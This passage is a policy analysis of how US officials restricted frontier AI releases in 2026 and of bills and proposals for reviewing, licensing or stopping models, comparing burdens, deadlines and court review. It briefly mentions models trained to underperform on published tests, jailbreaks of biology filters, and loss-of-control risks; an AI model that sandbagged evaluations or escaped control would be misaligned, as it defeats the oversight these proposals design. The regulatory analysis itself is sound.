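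Export controls reach further than a deployment licence would in one respect, since they can restrict access by a developer's own foreign staff and therefore internal use. They may be weakest against released weights. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, this exemption might even have helped Anthropic, and it would presumably help a developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download.

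### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

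The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. Officials had a veto over the first customers if Axios is right, but may only have received a list if OpenAI's wording is more accurate.

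OpenAI's announcement also attributes the limited release to the government's request and to the company's own uncertainty about the model. OpenAI warned that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". In tests on two web browsers, the model had found bugs and some components of an attack but had not assembled a complete one by itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was below the top tier of cyber risk in its framework, but gave as a reason for the phased release that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. Sam Altman wrote on social media that the company had been planning an open launch, so the government's request was probably the deciding reason.

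The case closely resembles the earlier hypothetical in which officials wanted to offer a model to vetted laboratories first. The developer had judged the residual risk acceptable, but officials preferred a slower plan. The developer's plan did not exceed any risk limit set by statute.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

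The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally defensible, since OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking any known rule. But at the time, a government order had made its main competitor's best models unavailable. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers who stay off the executive order's pathway now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Kessler heads the agency that would impose those restrictions, so his answer makes it hard to call the review wholly voluntary.

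### An unpublished framework and a public pledge

The White House said that the framework called for in the June order was ready by the 1 August deadline. The order had told agencies to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

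The government has good reason to keep its tests of hacking ability secret, because developers could train models to do badly on published tests, and the questions might help attackers. But the order classified only the benchmarking process. The government could publish how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can contest the decision without revealing any test questions. Secrecy about the procedure also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, because a company that was not at the briefing has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it knows nothing about.

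On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short public accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that companies should have:

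1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

None of the four gives the government a role in deciding whether to release a model. The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise.

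The accord left in place the powers the government had used in June. A company could follow all four steps and still receive a letter like Lutnick's. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclose and contain incidents, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central. The investigation gave the government another source of influence over the companies.

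### How the interventions compare with a licensing law

The Commerce Department's letter resembled a stop order because it removed models already on the market. But it required a licence, and Anthropic could not give foreigners access to the models until the department granted one or changed its mind. The burden therefore fell on Anthropic, as it would under an approval power. US drug law also puts the burden on the applicant.

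| | Refusal of a new drug | The letter to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Seven grounds in a statute | Broad national-security provisions, with no test for when a model is safe enough | None published |
| Findings | The FDA must explain its proposed refusal | None in the letter | None published |
| Deadline | 180 days, though the drug stays off the market if the FDA misses it | None | None published; OpenAI hoped for a couple of weeks |
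| Hearing | Before refusal, if there is a genuine dispute about the facts | None beforehand; private talks afterwards | Private talks |

The speed of the letter is the easiest part to defend. If officials honestly believed that anyone could soon use Fable 5 to break into hospitals and power stations, they could hardly have spent months consulting the public. But an emergency only justifies delaying the reasons and the hearing, not omitting them. The department had 18 days to state its reasons, with the sensitive parts removed if necessary, and the House members had offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

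*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their letter, which is a good list of what was missing. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, what would end the restrictions, and who would decide. One signatory, Jay Obernolte, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has a clause that would bar such actions.

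Export law does not require the department to answer most of these questions. The U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from most of the usual rules for agency procedure, including those on public consultation, hearings and judicial review. Congress was presumably thinking of sales of missile parts or advanced chips to foreign buyers, where secrecy and speed matter and domestic sales can continue. The same exemption leaves a company with much less protection when officials use export controls to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people.

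Some parts of the episode still look like supervisory review. Anthropic built the new filter itself, and no one has reported that officials designed it. But without a fixed standard, the company had to keep making offers until officials were satisfied, and it offered much more than a fix for one jailbreak. OpenAI's case is closer to managerial review, especially if officials approved the first 20 customers.

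Critics agreed on more than their politics would suggest. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is how a president could use such a power in secret. In its hypothetical example, officials choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The paper proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

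The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways. It argues that a regulator like the FDA has to work within limits set by Congress and give reasons that outsiders can challenge, whereas nobody knows what made these models too dangerous or safe enough. The comparison is fair on procedure, but an FDA-style regulator would review every covered model and could hold one back for months, while the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. A developer might reasonably prefer the informal system if such interventions stayed rare and short, but nothing in that system guarantees that they will.

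Transformer shares Anthropic's view that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, but calls the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after launch. Transformer also found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about the capability itself. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but an official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause its release and that the company had not agreed. If so, the two companies may have been treated differently because only OpenAI agreed. A published standard would have let outsiders check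 whether the government was treating them alike.

Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases. When a Republican member pressed him on whether his agency needed better policies before it got more money for enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

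## Mandatory review before release: advice or approval

In June 2026, officials intervened over two companies' models because those models worried them, and no statute specified what they should do with their findings. Several proposals would instead have an examiner review every covered model. The proposals differ on what happens when the examiner and the developer disagree.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. The developer's testers got past the biology filters four times in 10,000 attempts, and its managers judged the remaining risk acceptable. In May, outside testers find a technique that works three times in 100 and advise the developer to delay the release until it fixes the problem. The developer thinks the technique yields only fragments of useful information and wants to release on schedule.

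### Advice that a developer can reject

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would let the developer release the model, because CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". But the developer would have to publicly disclose that government testers had found a weakness in its filters, and explain why it was releasing the model anyway. OpenAI also wants developers to remain liable for severe harms, so a weak explanation could hurt the company in court.

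The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and equipment, and would cover only the most capable models. Federal agencies would also have to avoid models without a recognised safety evaluation. That would give developers a commercial reason to take part, but a model that did badly in its evaluation would apparently still qualify.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this review "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because a developer can release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. The review would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. The institute expects the shortage to be in experts and classified computing facilities, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. It accepts the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and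 its public, but points out that neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. The institute also worries that Congress might do this before CAISI is ready. California could then no longer penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and no working federal review would be in place.

Critics are right that CAISI lacks capacity, but its design also limits it. Even with unlimited staff, CAISI would produce better warnings that the developer in the example could still ignore.

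Even if the review were only advisory, a developer might not dare to release a model against the advice. Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes Dean Ball's view that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. Zvi is less sure, expecting that if a result were alarming enough, national security officials would act whether or not a statute allowed it, and the companies would comply. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which arrived ten days after OpenAI published its blueprint, makes this seem realistic. For CAISI's role to be purely advisory, Congress would also have to limit what other officials could do with its advice.

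### Taking part without having to pass

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a harsher penalty and sounds much stricter. The bill's text does not support Biometric Update's description of its tests as "pre-market approvals".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over whatever materials the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that broke either requirement could not deploy its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would offer tests, give the developer a formal report on the risks and develop recommended safeguards. The bill does not set a standard that models must meet, require developers to adopt the recommendations,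 or let the department reject a model.

The Energy Department therefore could not refuse a model that had taken part in the testing, even if it performed terribly. The developer in the example could release on 1 June. It would not have to publish the report or explain its decision, as it would under OpenAI's plan, and the tests could be classified. The public might never learn of the disagreement.

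The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. If participating means completing the tests, a slow department could keep a model off the market without finding it unsafe. Officials could also keep requesting material, since a developer that had not yet answered would be out of compliance. A developer would have good grounds to object to both tactics, because the bill limits requests to what is "necessary to carry out the program" and its stated purpose is to supply Congress with evidence. A court would probably not conclude that the bill implies a power to refuse release.

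Licensing might come later, as the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) accepts that the bill gives the department no power to regulate models, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly become an active one.

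If Congress turned the programme into a licensing system, it would need to shorten the bill's list of harms. The list includes loss of control and threats to infrastructure, but also a significant erosion of "economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Measuring these economic effects does little harm, but an official who could refuse a model because of them would be setting industrial policy.

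### A power to block, and who can trigger it

Anthropic published its own proposal on 10 June, the day after it released Fable 5 and two days before Lutnick's letter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should undergo testing as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. He said the company had supported transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because the dangers were then too vague for good rules, but that Mythos's ability to find software flaws had since made them concrete. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

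Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies, which partly answers the accusation that regulation protects large developers from competition, but a growing rival would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

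As one possible approach, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports, model documentation or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or independent.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards.

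Only the fourth is about whether a model is too dangerous. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic suggests several safeguards against abuse of this power, which legislators could combine as they liked. The agency might have to sue for any remedy, as it would under the bill that Anthropic drafted in October. In an emergency it could impose a temporary measure, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast hearing in court. The most unusual safeguard would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

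That last rule would transfer much of the decision from the developer to the evaluator and leave officials to enforce it. In the example, the agency could go to court if an independent evaluator agreed with the government testers' warning and called the risk significant. If the evaluator sided with the developer, the agency could do nothing unless the developer's own assessment or the evaluation process was at fault. This protects developers well from political interference, but much then depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic would let developers hire their own at first. To discourage them from shopping around for a lenient one, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

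The framework does not define "significant", so whether an evaluator uses that word could decide whether a model stays on the market. A developer would also have a reason to choose a milder word in its own assessment. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job. If that agency also enforced the rules, the ban on an enforcer using its own assessment would mean little.

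The comparison with aircraft also fails on timing, because a new type of aircraft needs approval before it enters service. Anthropic's framework would require a developer to publish a model's documentation when it deploys the model, and to have an evaluator review risk reports published at least every six months. It would not require the developer to wait for that review before deploying. In the example, the developer could probably release the model on 1 June, and its decision would stand unless a court or a temporary measure overrode it. The clearest power to prevent a release is the ban on further models, which applies only after an earlier violation.

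*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approving models, treats this difference as unimportant. It argues that a regulator that can force a recall effectively controls releases as well, and is "an approval regulator in all but name". Developers would certainly hesitate to release a model they expected to have to withdraw. But the two powers differ when the evidence is inconclusive, because the burden of proof falls on different sides.

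### Approval from training to release

The licensing option for frontier models took shape in 2023. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported licensing in Senate testimony that spring. A few months later, Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) compares licensing with a milder system, in which a supervisory authority would fine developers that broke safety standards and could ban the worst offenders from the market. The paper argues that licensing is justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other approaches seem inadequate. It says that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might be excessive. It also considers a second licence for developing a model, because thieves could steal a model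 before its release and companies often use models internally first.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested four safety standards as a minimum for a deployment licence:

- a thorough assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities and of how well the developer can control it
- scrutiny by outside experts
- a standard protocol that ties the assessed risk to the way the developer may deploy the model
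- monitoring after release, with a new assessment if important information emerges

Whether the developer in the example may release its model depends mostly on the protocol. The developer has assessed the model and let outsiders examine it, so it would satisfy a law that required only those two steps, despite the bad result. It would have to wait if the protocol ruled out public release for any model whose biology filters fail three times in 100. The paper left the content of such protocols for others to develop and warned that suitable tests hardly existed.

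*Certified Safe* adds a detailed procedure, in which a board of officials and independent experts can hold up the project at several points:

| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it intends to use | Whether the model needs certification, normally above 10²⁶ operations |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety measures and proof of secure data centres | Whether training may begin |
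| Training | Test results to compare with the forecasts, and a plan of experiments | Whether to pause training, and which requirements the finished model must meet |
| Proof of compliance | Experimental results and an argument for each requirement | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and under what conditions |
| After release | Further tests and incident reports | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

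Under this scheme, the developer loses the final say before it has a model. The main reason to intervene so early is that the model could be stolen. If a model turned out to be much more capable than forecast, the board could pause training until security was strong enough to protect it.

The authority would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments to check the reported results. *Certified Safe* suggests that the authority not tell the developer which experiments it will repeat, to discourage fraud.

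The requirements are supposed to be as concrete as those for aircraft. One US rule, for instance, requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual design. In the example, the board might have required filters that fail at most once in 1,000 attacks. The filters meet that limit in the developer's own tests, but against the new technique they fail 30 times as often as allowed. This is supervisory review because the developer then proposes the remedy, which could be to improve the filters or apply for a different kind of release, perhaps to vetted laboratories only.

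The scheme would also give the board more freedom by having it meet once more, after the developer has met every requirement, to judge the model's readiness as a whole. *Certified Safe* recommends this because a list of specific requirements can miss a danger and create an illusion of safety. But by agreeing to the list, the regulator was supposed to have accepted that meeting it would be enough. If the board found a gap at that meeting, it could instead add a requirement, give its reasons and let the developer try to meet it.

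The board also writes a "deployment card" that sets out where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Unless a statute limits these conditions, the board could use the card to choose the developer's customers.

No US jurisdiction has enacted either licensing scheme. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the milder parts of the 2023 paper, such as published risk assessments and reporting. OpenAI's blueprint expressly rules out an approval requirement, a move away from its chief executive's 2023 position. Amodei has revived the comparison with aircraft, but Anthropic's framework does not require developers to wait for a certificate.

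In Congress, the discussion has shifted from licensing towards powers to stop particular models. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

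### When silence means yes

A legislature that wanted approval before release might set a deadline to protect developers from slow officials, and let developers release their models if the deadline passed without a decision. The approval power would then become a power to object. Early approval might let a developer release a few weeks sooner, but officials could stop a release only by finding grounds to object before the deadline.

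Suppose three developers each submit a model on the same day. Each team of officials works on one model at a time and needs 45 days to evaluate it. The table shows how many of the three models officials would fully evaluate before release if they found no reason to object.

| Rule | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after 60 days by default | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Release after 60 days by default, with one 30-day extension | 2 | 3 | 3 |
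| No release without approval | 3, the last on day 135 | 3, the last on day 90 | 3, all on day 45 |

With three teams, both rules give the same result. With one team, release by default allows two models to be released without a full evaluation, while the approval rule keeps a possibly harmless model off the market for four and a half months. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a time-limited extension for CAISI's evaluations. Here, an extension would let the team finish one more evaluation, but the third model would still be released unexamined.

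Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public would lose only CAISI's advice if the agency missed the deadline, because CAISI could not have blocked the release anyway. If Congress gave CAISI the power to refuse a release and kept the rest of the blueprint, CAISI would lose its chance to object by missing the deadline.

Officials may be able to turn a power to object back into a power to approve. If the statute lets them refuse a model because they have too little information, they can object just before the deadline to every model they have not finished testing. If each request for more data restarts the clock, they can also delay release by asking repeatedly, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. To preserve release by default, a legislature would have to limit both tactics, perhaps by pausing the clock only while the developer prepares an answer. But if it forbids officials to object for lack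 of information, developers benefit from submitting files that are hard to understand.

The choice of default also affects who wants a well-staffed authority. If release is the default, a government that dislikes regulation can weaken the review by leaving posts empty, without repealing any rules. If approval is required, empty posts delay developers' products, so they have a reason to lobby for more examiners or to help pay for them, as US drug companies do.

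## Orders to stop a model: the bills of 2026

The main AI safety bills in Congress would let developers deploy models without waiting for permission, but would let the government stop a model that looked dangerous enough. How well this protects a developer depends on what officials must find before they act and how soon a court can review their decision.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over three years:

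- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed evaluator.

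The Secretary of Commerce could issue a stop order to a developer of any size. The order could cover the development and internal use of a model as well as its deployment.

### Must the developer obey its evaluator?

The evaluator judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reports at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it finds a weakness, it recommends a correction, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The evaluator then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

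The bill's text, as the U.S. House of Representatives has it, does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendation. Penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a company that fails to hire an evaluator, give it access, answer it or publish its findings, but not to one that rejects its advice. The rules on evaluators' licences also suggest that the company need not follow the recommendation. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make.

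Two other phrases are less clear. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Since only evaluators hold licences under the bill, this probably means corrective action by an evaluator. But licence applicants must propose a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, which is a stronger word than "recommending". An ambitious Under Secretary might rely on this wording to try to make recommendations binding. A developer could reply that Congress would have stated such an important duty explicitly.

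The rules on safety frameworks offer a better route to binding standards. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, including for how a developer decides whether to deploy a model. Large developers would have to comply with their frameworks, and the U.S. Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that duty. If a minimum requirement made every framework rule out releases above a certain level of risk, a court could block such a release even without an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and the bill mostly calls for frameworks to explain procedures. A court might reject a rule that set a risk limit for these reasons, but the bill's text does not clearly exclude one.

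Evaluators could lose their licence for missing a danger but not for exaggerating one, which gives them a reason to be cautious. They also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays its evaluator and could hire another if it dislikes the advice.

### A present risk of a later disaster

The Commerce Secretary, by contrast, could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that finding would not take the model's benefits into account. A Secretary who found such a risk could still decide not to act, perhaps because hospitals depended on the model. But a change in the model's price or competitors could not be grounds for an order.

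The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. The risk must therefore exist now or soon, but the disaster could be years away, despite what the word "imminent" suggests. For example, a model on sale today with a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe over the next decade presents that risk today.

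Three hypothetical models show how the two tests differ:

| Benefit | Risk | Evaluator's test | Can the Secretary stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 2% chance of $500 billion in damage | Fails: the expected harm is $10 billion | Yes, if 2% is "material" |
| $5 billion | 1% chance of $20 billion in damage | Passes: the expected harm is $200 million | Yes, if 1% is "material" |
| $100 million | 30% chance of $900 million in damage | Passes: the damage is too small to count | No, for the same reason |

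The second model could pass its evaluation and receive a stop order in the same week. The third model's expected harm would exceed its expected benefit, but neither test covers it because the damage would stay below $1 billion.

On this reading, "imminent" excludes little more than the risks of models not yet built. The stricter limit is "material", which the bill does not define. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour low. Officials and developers could argue for a long time about whether a low risk is material.

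A developer would have a decent argument for a narrower reading. Evaluators must refer a model to the Secretary if its safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words imply that some models with inadequate safeguards pose no imminent catastrophic risk. But a model fails the evaluator's test only if its catastrophic risk outweighs its benefits, so on the broad reading nearly every failing model would qualify and the quoted words would be pointless. However, courts usually apply a statute's own definition even if the defined word ordinarily means something narrower. I am not confident that either reading would prevail.

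There is also a good reason for a broad power, since nobody can predict when a terrorist will ask a model for help. Officials who had to wait for an impending attack would nearly always be too late. A better rule would keep "present risk" as the trigger and specify how large the risk must be, with a lower threshold for larger disasters.

The definition would also have affected Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Rival chatbots therefore would not count. Anthropic could instead have relied on the main definition, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available".

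### What an order must contain

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk is too urgent for that. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who never publishes methods avoids this duty, so Congress should probably require the Secretary to publish them.

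Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions. The Secretary must also lift any part of it that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to do so.

These rules bring the power much closer to supervisory review than its broad trigger suggests. The Secretary can propose a remedy, but a developer that removes the danger in another way is entitled to have the order lifted. An order limiting a model to vetted laboratories could not outlast the risk that justified it, an assurance Anthropic did not have in June.

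### Forty-five days without a court

A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to apply for a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, must hold the hearing, and the Secretary must decide the application within 30 days of receiving it. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever comes first. The Secretary must issue a final order before then to keep the model off the market.

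| Day | What happens if each side takes as long as the bill allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the application |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has just replaced it with a final order |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 days |

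A developer can shorten the wait by applying on the first day, because the Secretary then has to decide by day 30 and the provisional order lapses by day 37. Delay by the Secretary helps the developer, since the provisional order still lapses on day 45 and a final order has to wait for the decision.

At the hearing, the developer has the right to see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the bill does not define adequate evidence, and the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified.

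Under the FRONTIER Act, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. The Secretary can therefore stop a developer for up to 45 days before a judge may consider whether the order was reasonable. If the Secretary then lets the order lapse, a court can never review it except on those constitutional claims. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an equally long stop under the Act could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

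The constitutional exception is also narrower than it first appears. It covers a claim that the stop-order section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not obviously cover a developer that accepts the law as valid but argues that the Secretary used it to punish the company for its political speech. Courts might hear that claim anyway, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

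A developer whose model brings in $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over 45 days, or $55 million a day. The civil penalty for breaking an order is at most $10 million per violation per day, so it might be cheaper to pay the fine and keep selling, but the company would be unlikely to do so because anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for ruling. The order normally stays in force until the court rules. The court can overturn it only under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which defers to the regulator.

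The bill bars the Secretary from issuing another provisional order against much the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. But a newly discovered jailbreak might well count as a material difference, and testers often find new jailbreaks. A hostile Secretary could perhaps issue several orders in a row.

### One route for the whole government

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on an older law unless it expressly mentioned the new section. A developer could immediately ask a court to block an action that broke this rule, but would have to wait longer to get to court over a legal provisional order.

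It is less certain that the clause would have barred the June directive against Anthropic, because that depends on the government's reason for acting. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that someone would use Fable 5 for a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage, the clause would have barred export controls. If he wanted to keep a useful tool from foreign intelligence services, without expecting a disaster on that scale, the clause would not have applied.

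The department could have defended the directive under the provision on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick's letter relied on. Anthropic could have cited officials' later remarks about the model's risks and argued that fear of a catastrophe was a "substantial part" of the reason for the directive. A judge would then have had to determine the government's motive, much as the Supreme Court did with California's ban on nuclear plants.

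The broad definition of "imminent" would help the developer here, because the more risks it includes, the more government actions have to go through the new procedure. But the clause has a strange gap. Officials must follow the procedure if they fear a catastrophe, but can use any power they already have if they fear something smaller. Congress could close the gap by applying the procedure to every restriction based on what a model can do, with exceptions for specific powers it wanted to keep.

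Lutnick could also have used the new procedure, since it gives the power to the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic would have received a preliminary explanation and a list of conditions for lifting the order, and congressional committees would have got a copy within three days. The public might have learned less, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

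The clause would also do little about a request like the one to OpenAI. It makes an improper restriction unenforceable, but a request is already unenforceable, and OpenAI would still have known that the person asking could stop its model for 45 days.

A separate part of the bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. As worded, it would also override state requirements for outside certification or approval before a release. It may not override a direct ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, such as the one New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later removed. If it does not, a state could lose its reporting law but still adopt the stricter ban.

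### Asking a judge first

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that officials could not act alone even after finding an imminent risk. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model.

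That last rule alone would not prevent another directive like the one in June, because the Commerce Department itself issued that one. The need for a judge would protect Anthropic, but only if the final wording also stopped the department from using its export powers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The most important difference supporting this view is the draft's requirement to persuade a judge first. The draft also covers fewer dangers. It is limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

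Whether a judge should rule before an order takes effect depends partly on how often officials raise false alarms. Suppose a dangerous model causes $100 million in expected harm each day it stays available, while a harmless one brings $20 million a day in benefits. Suppose also that a judge takes 10 days to decide and is always right.

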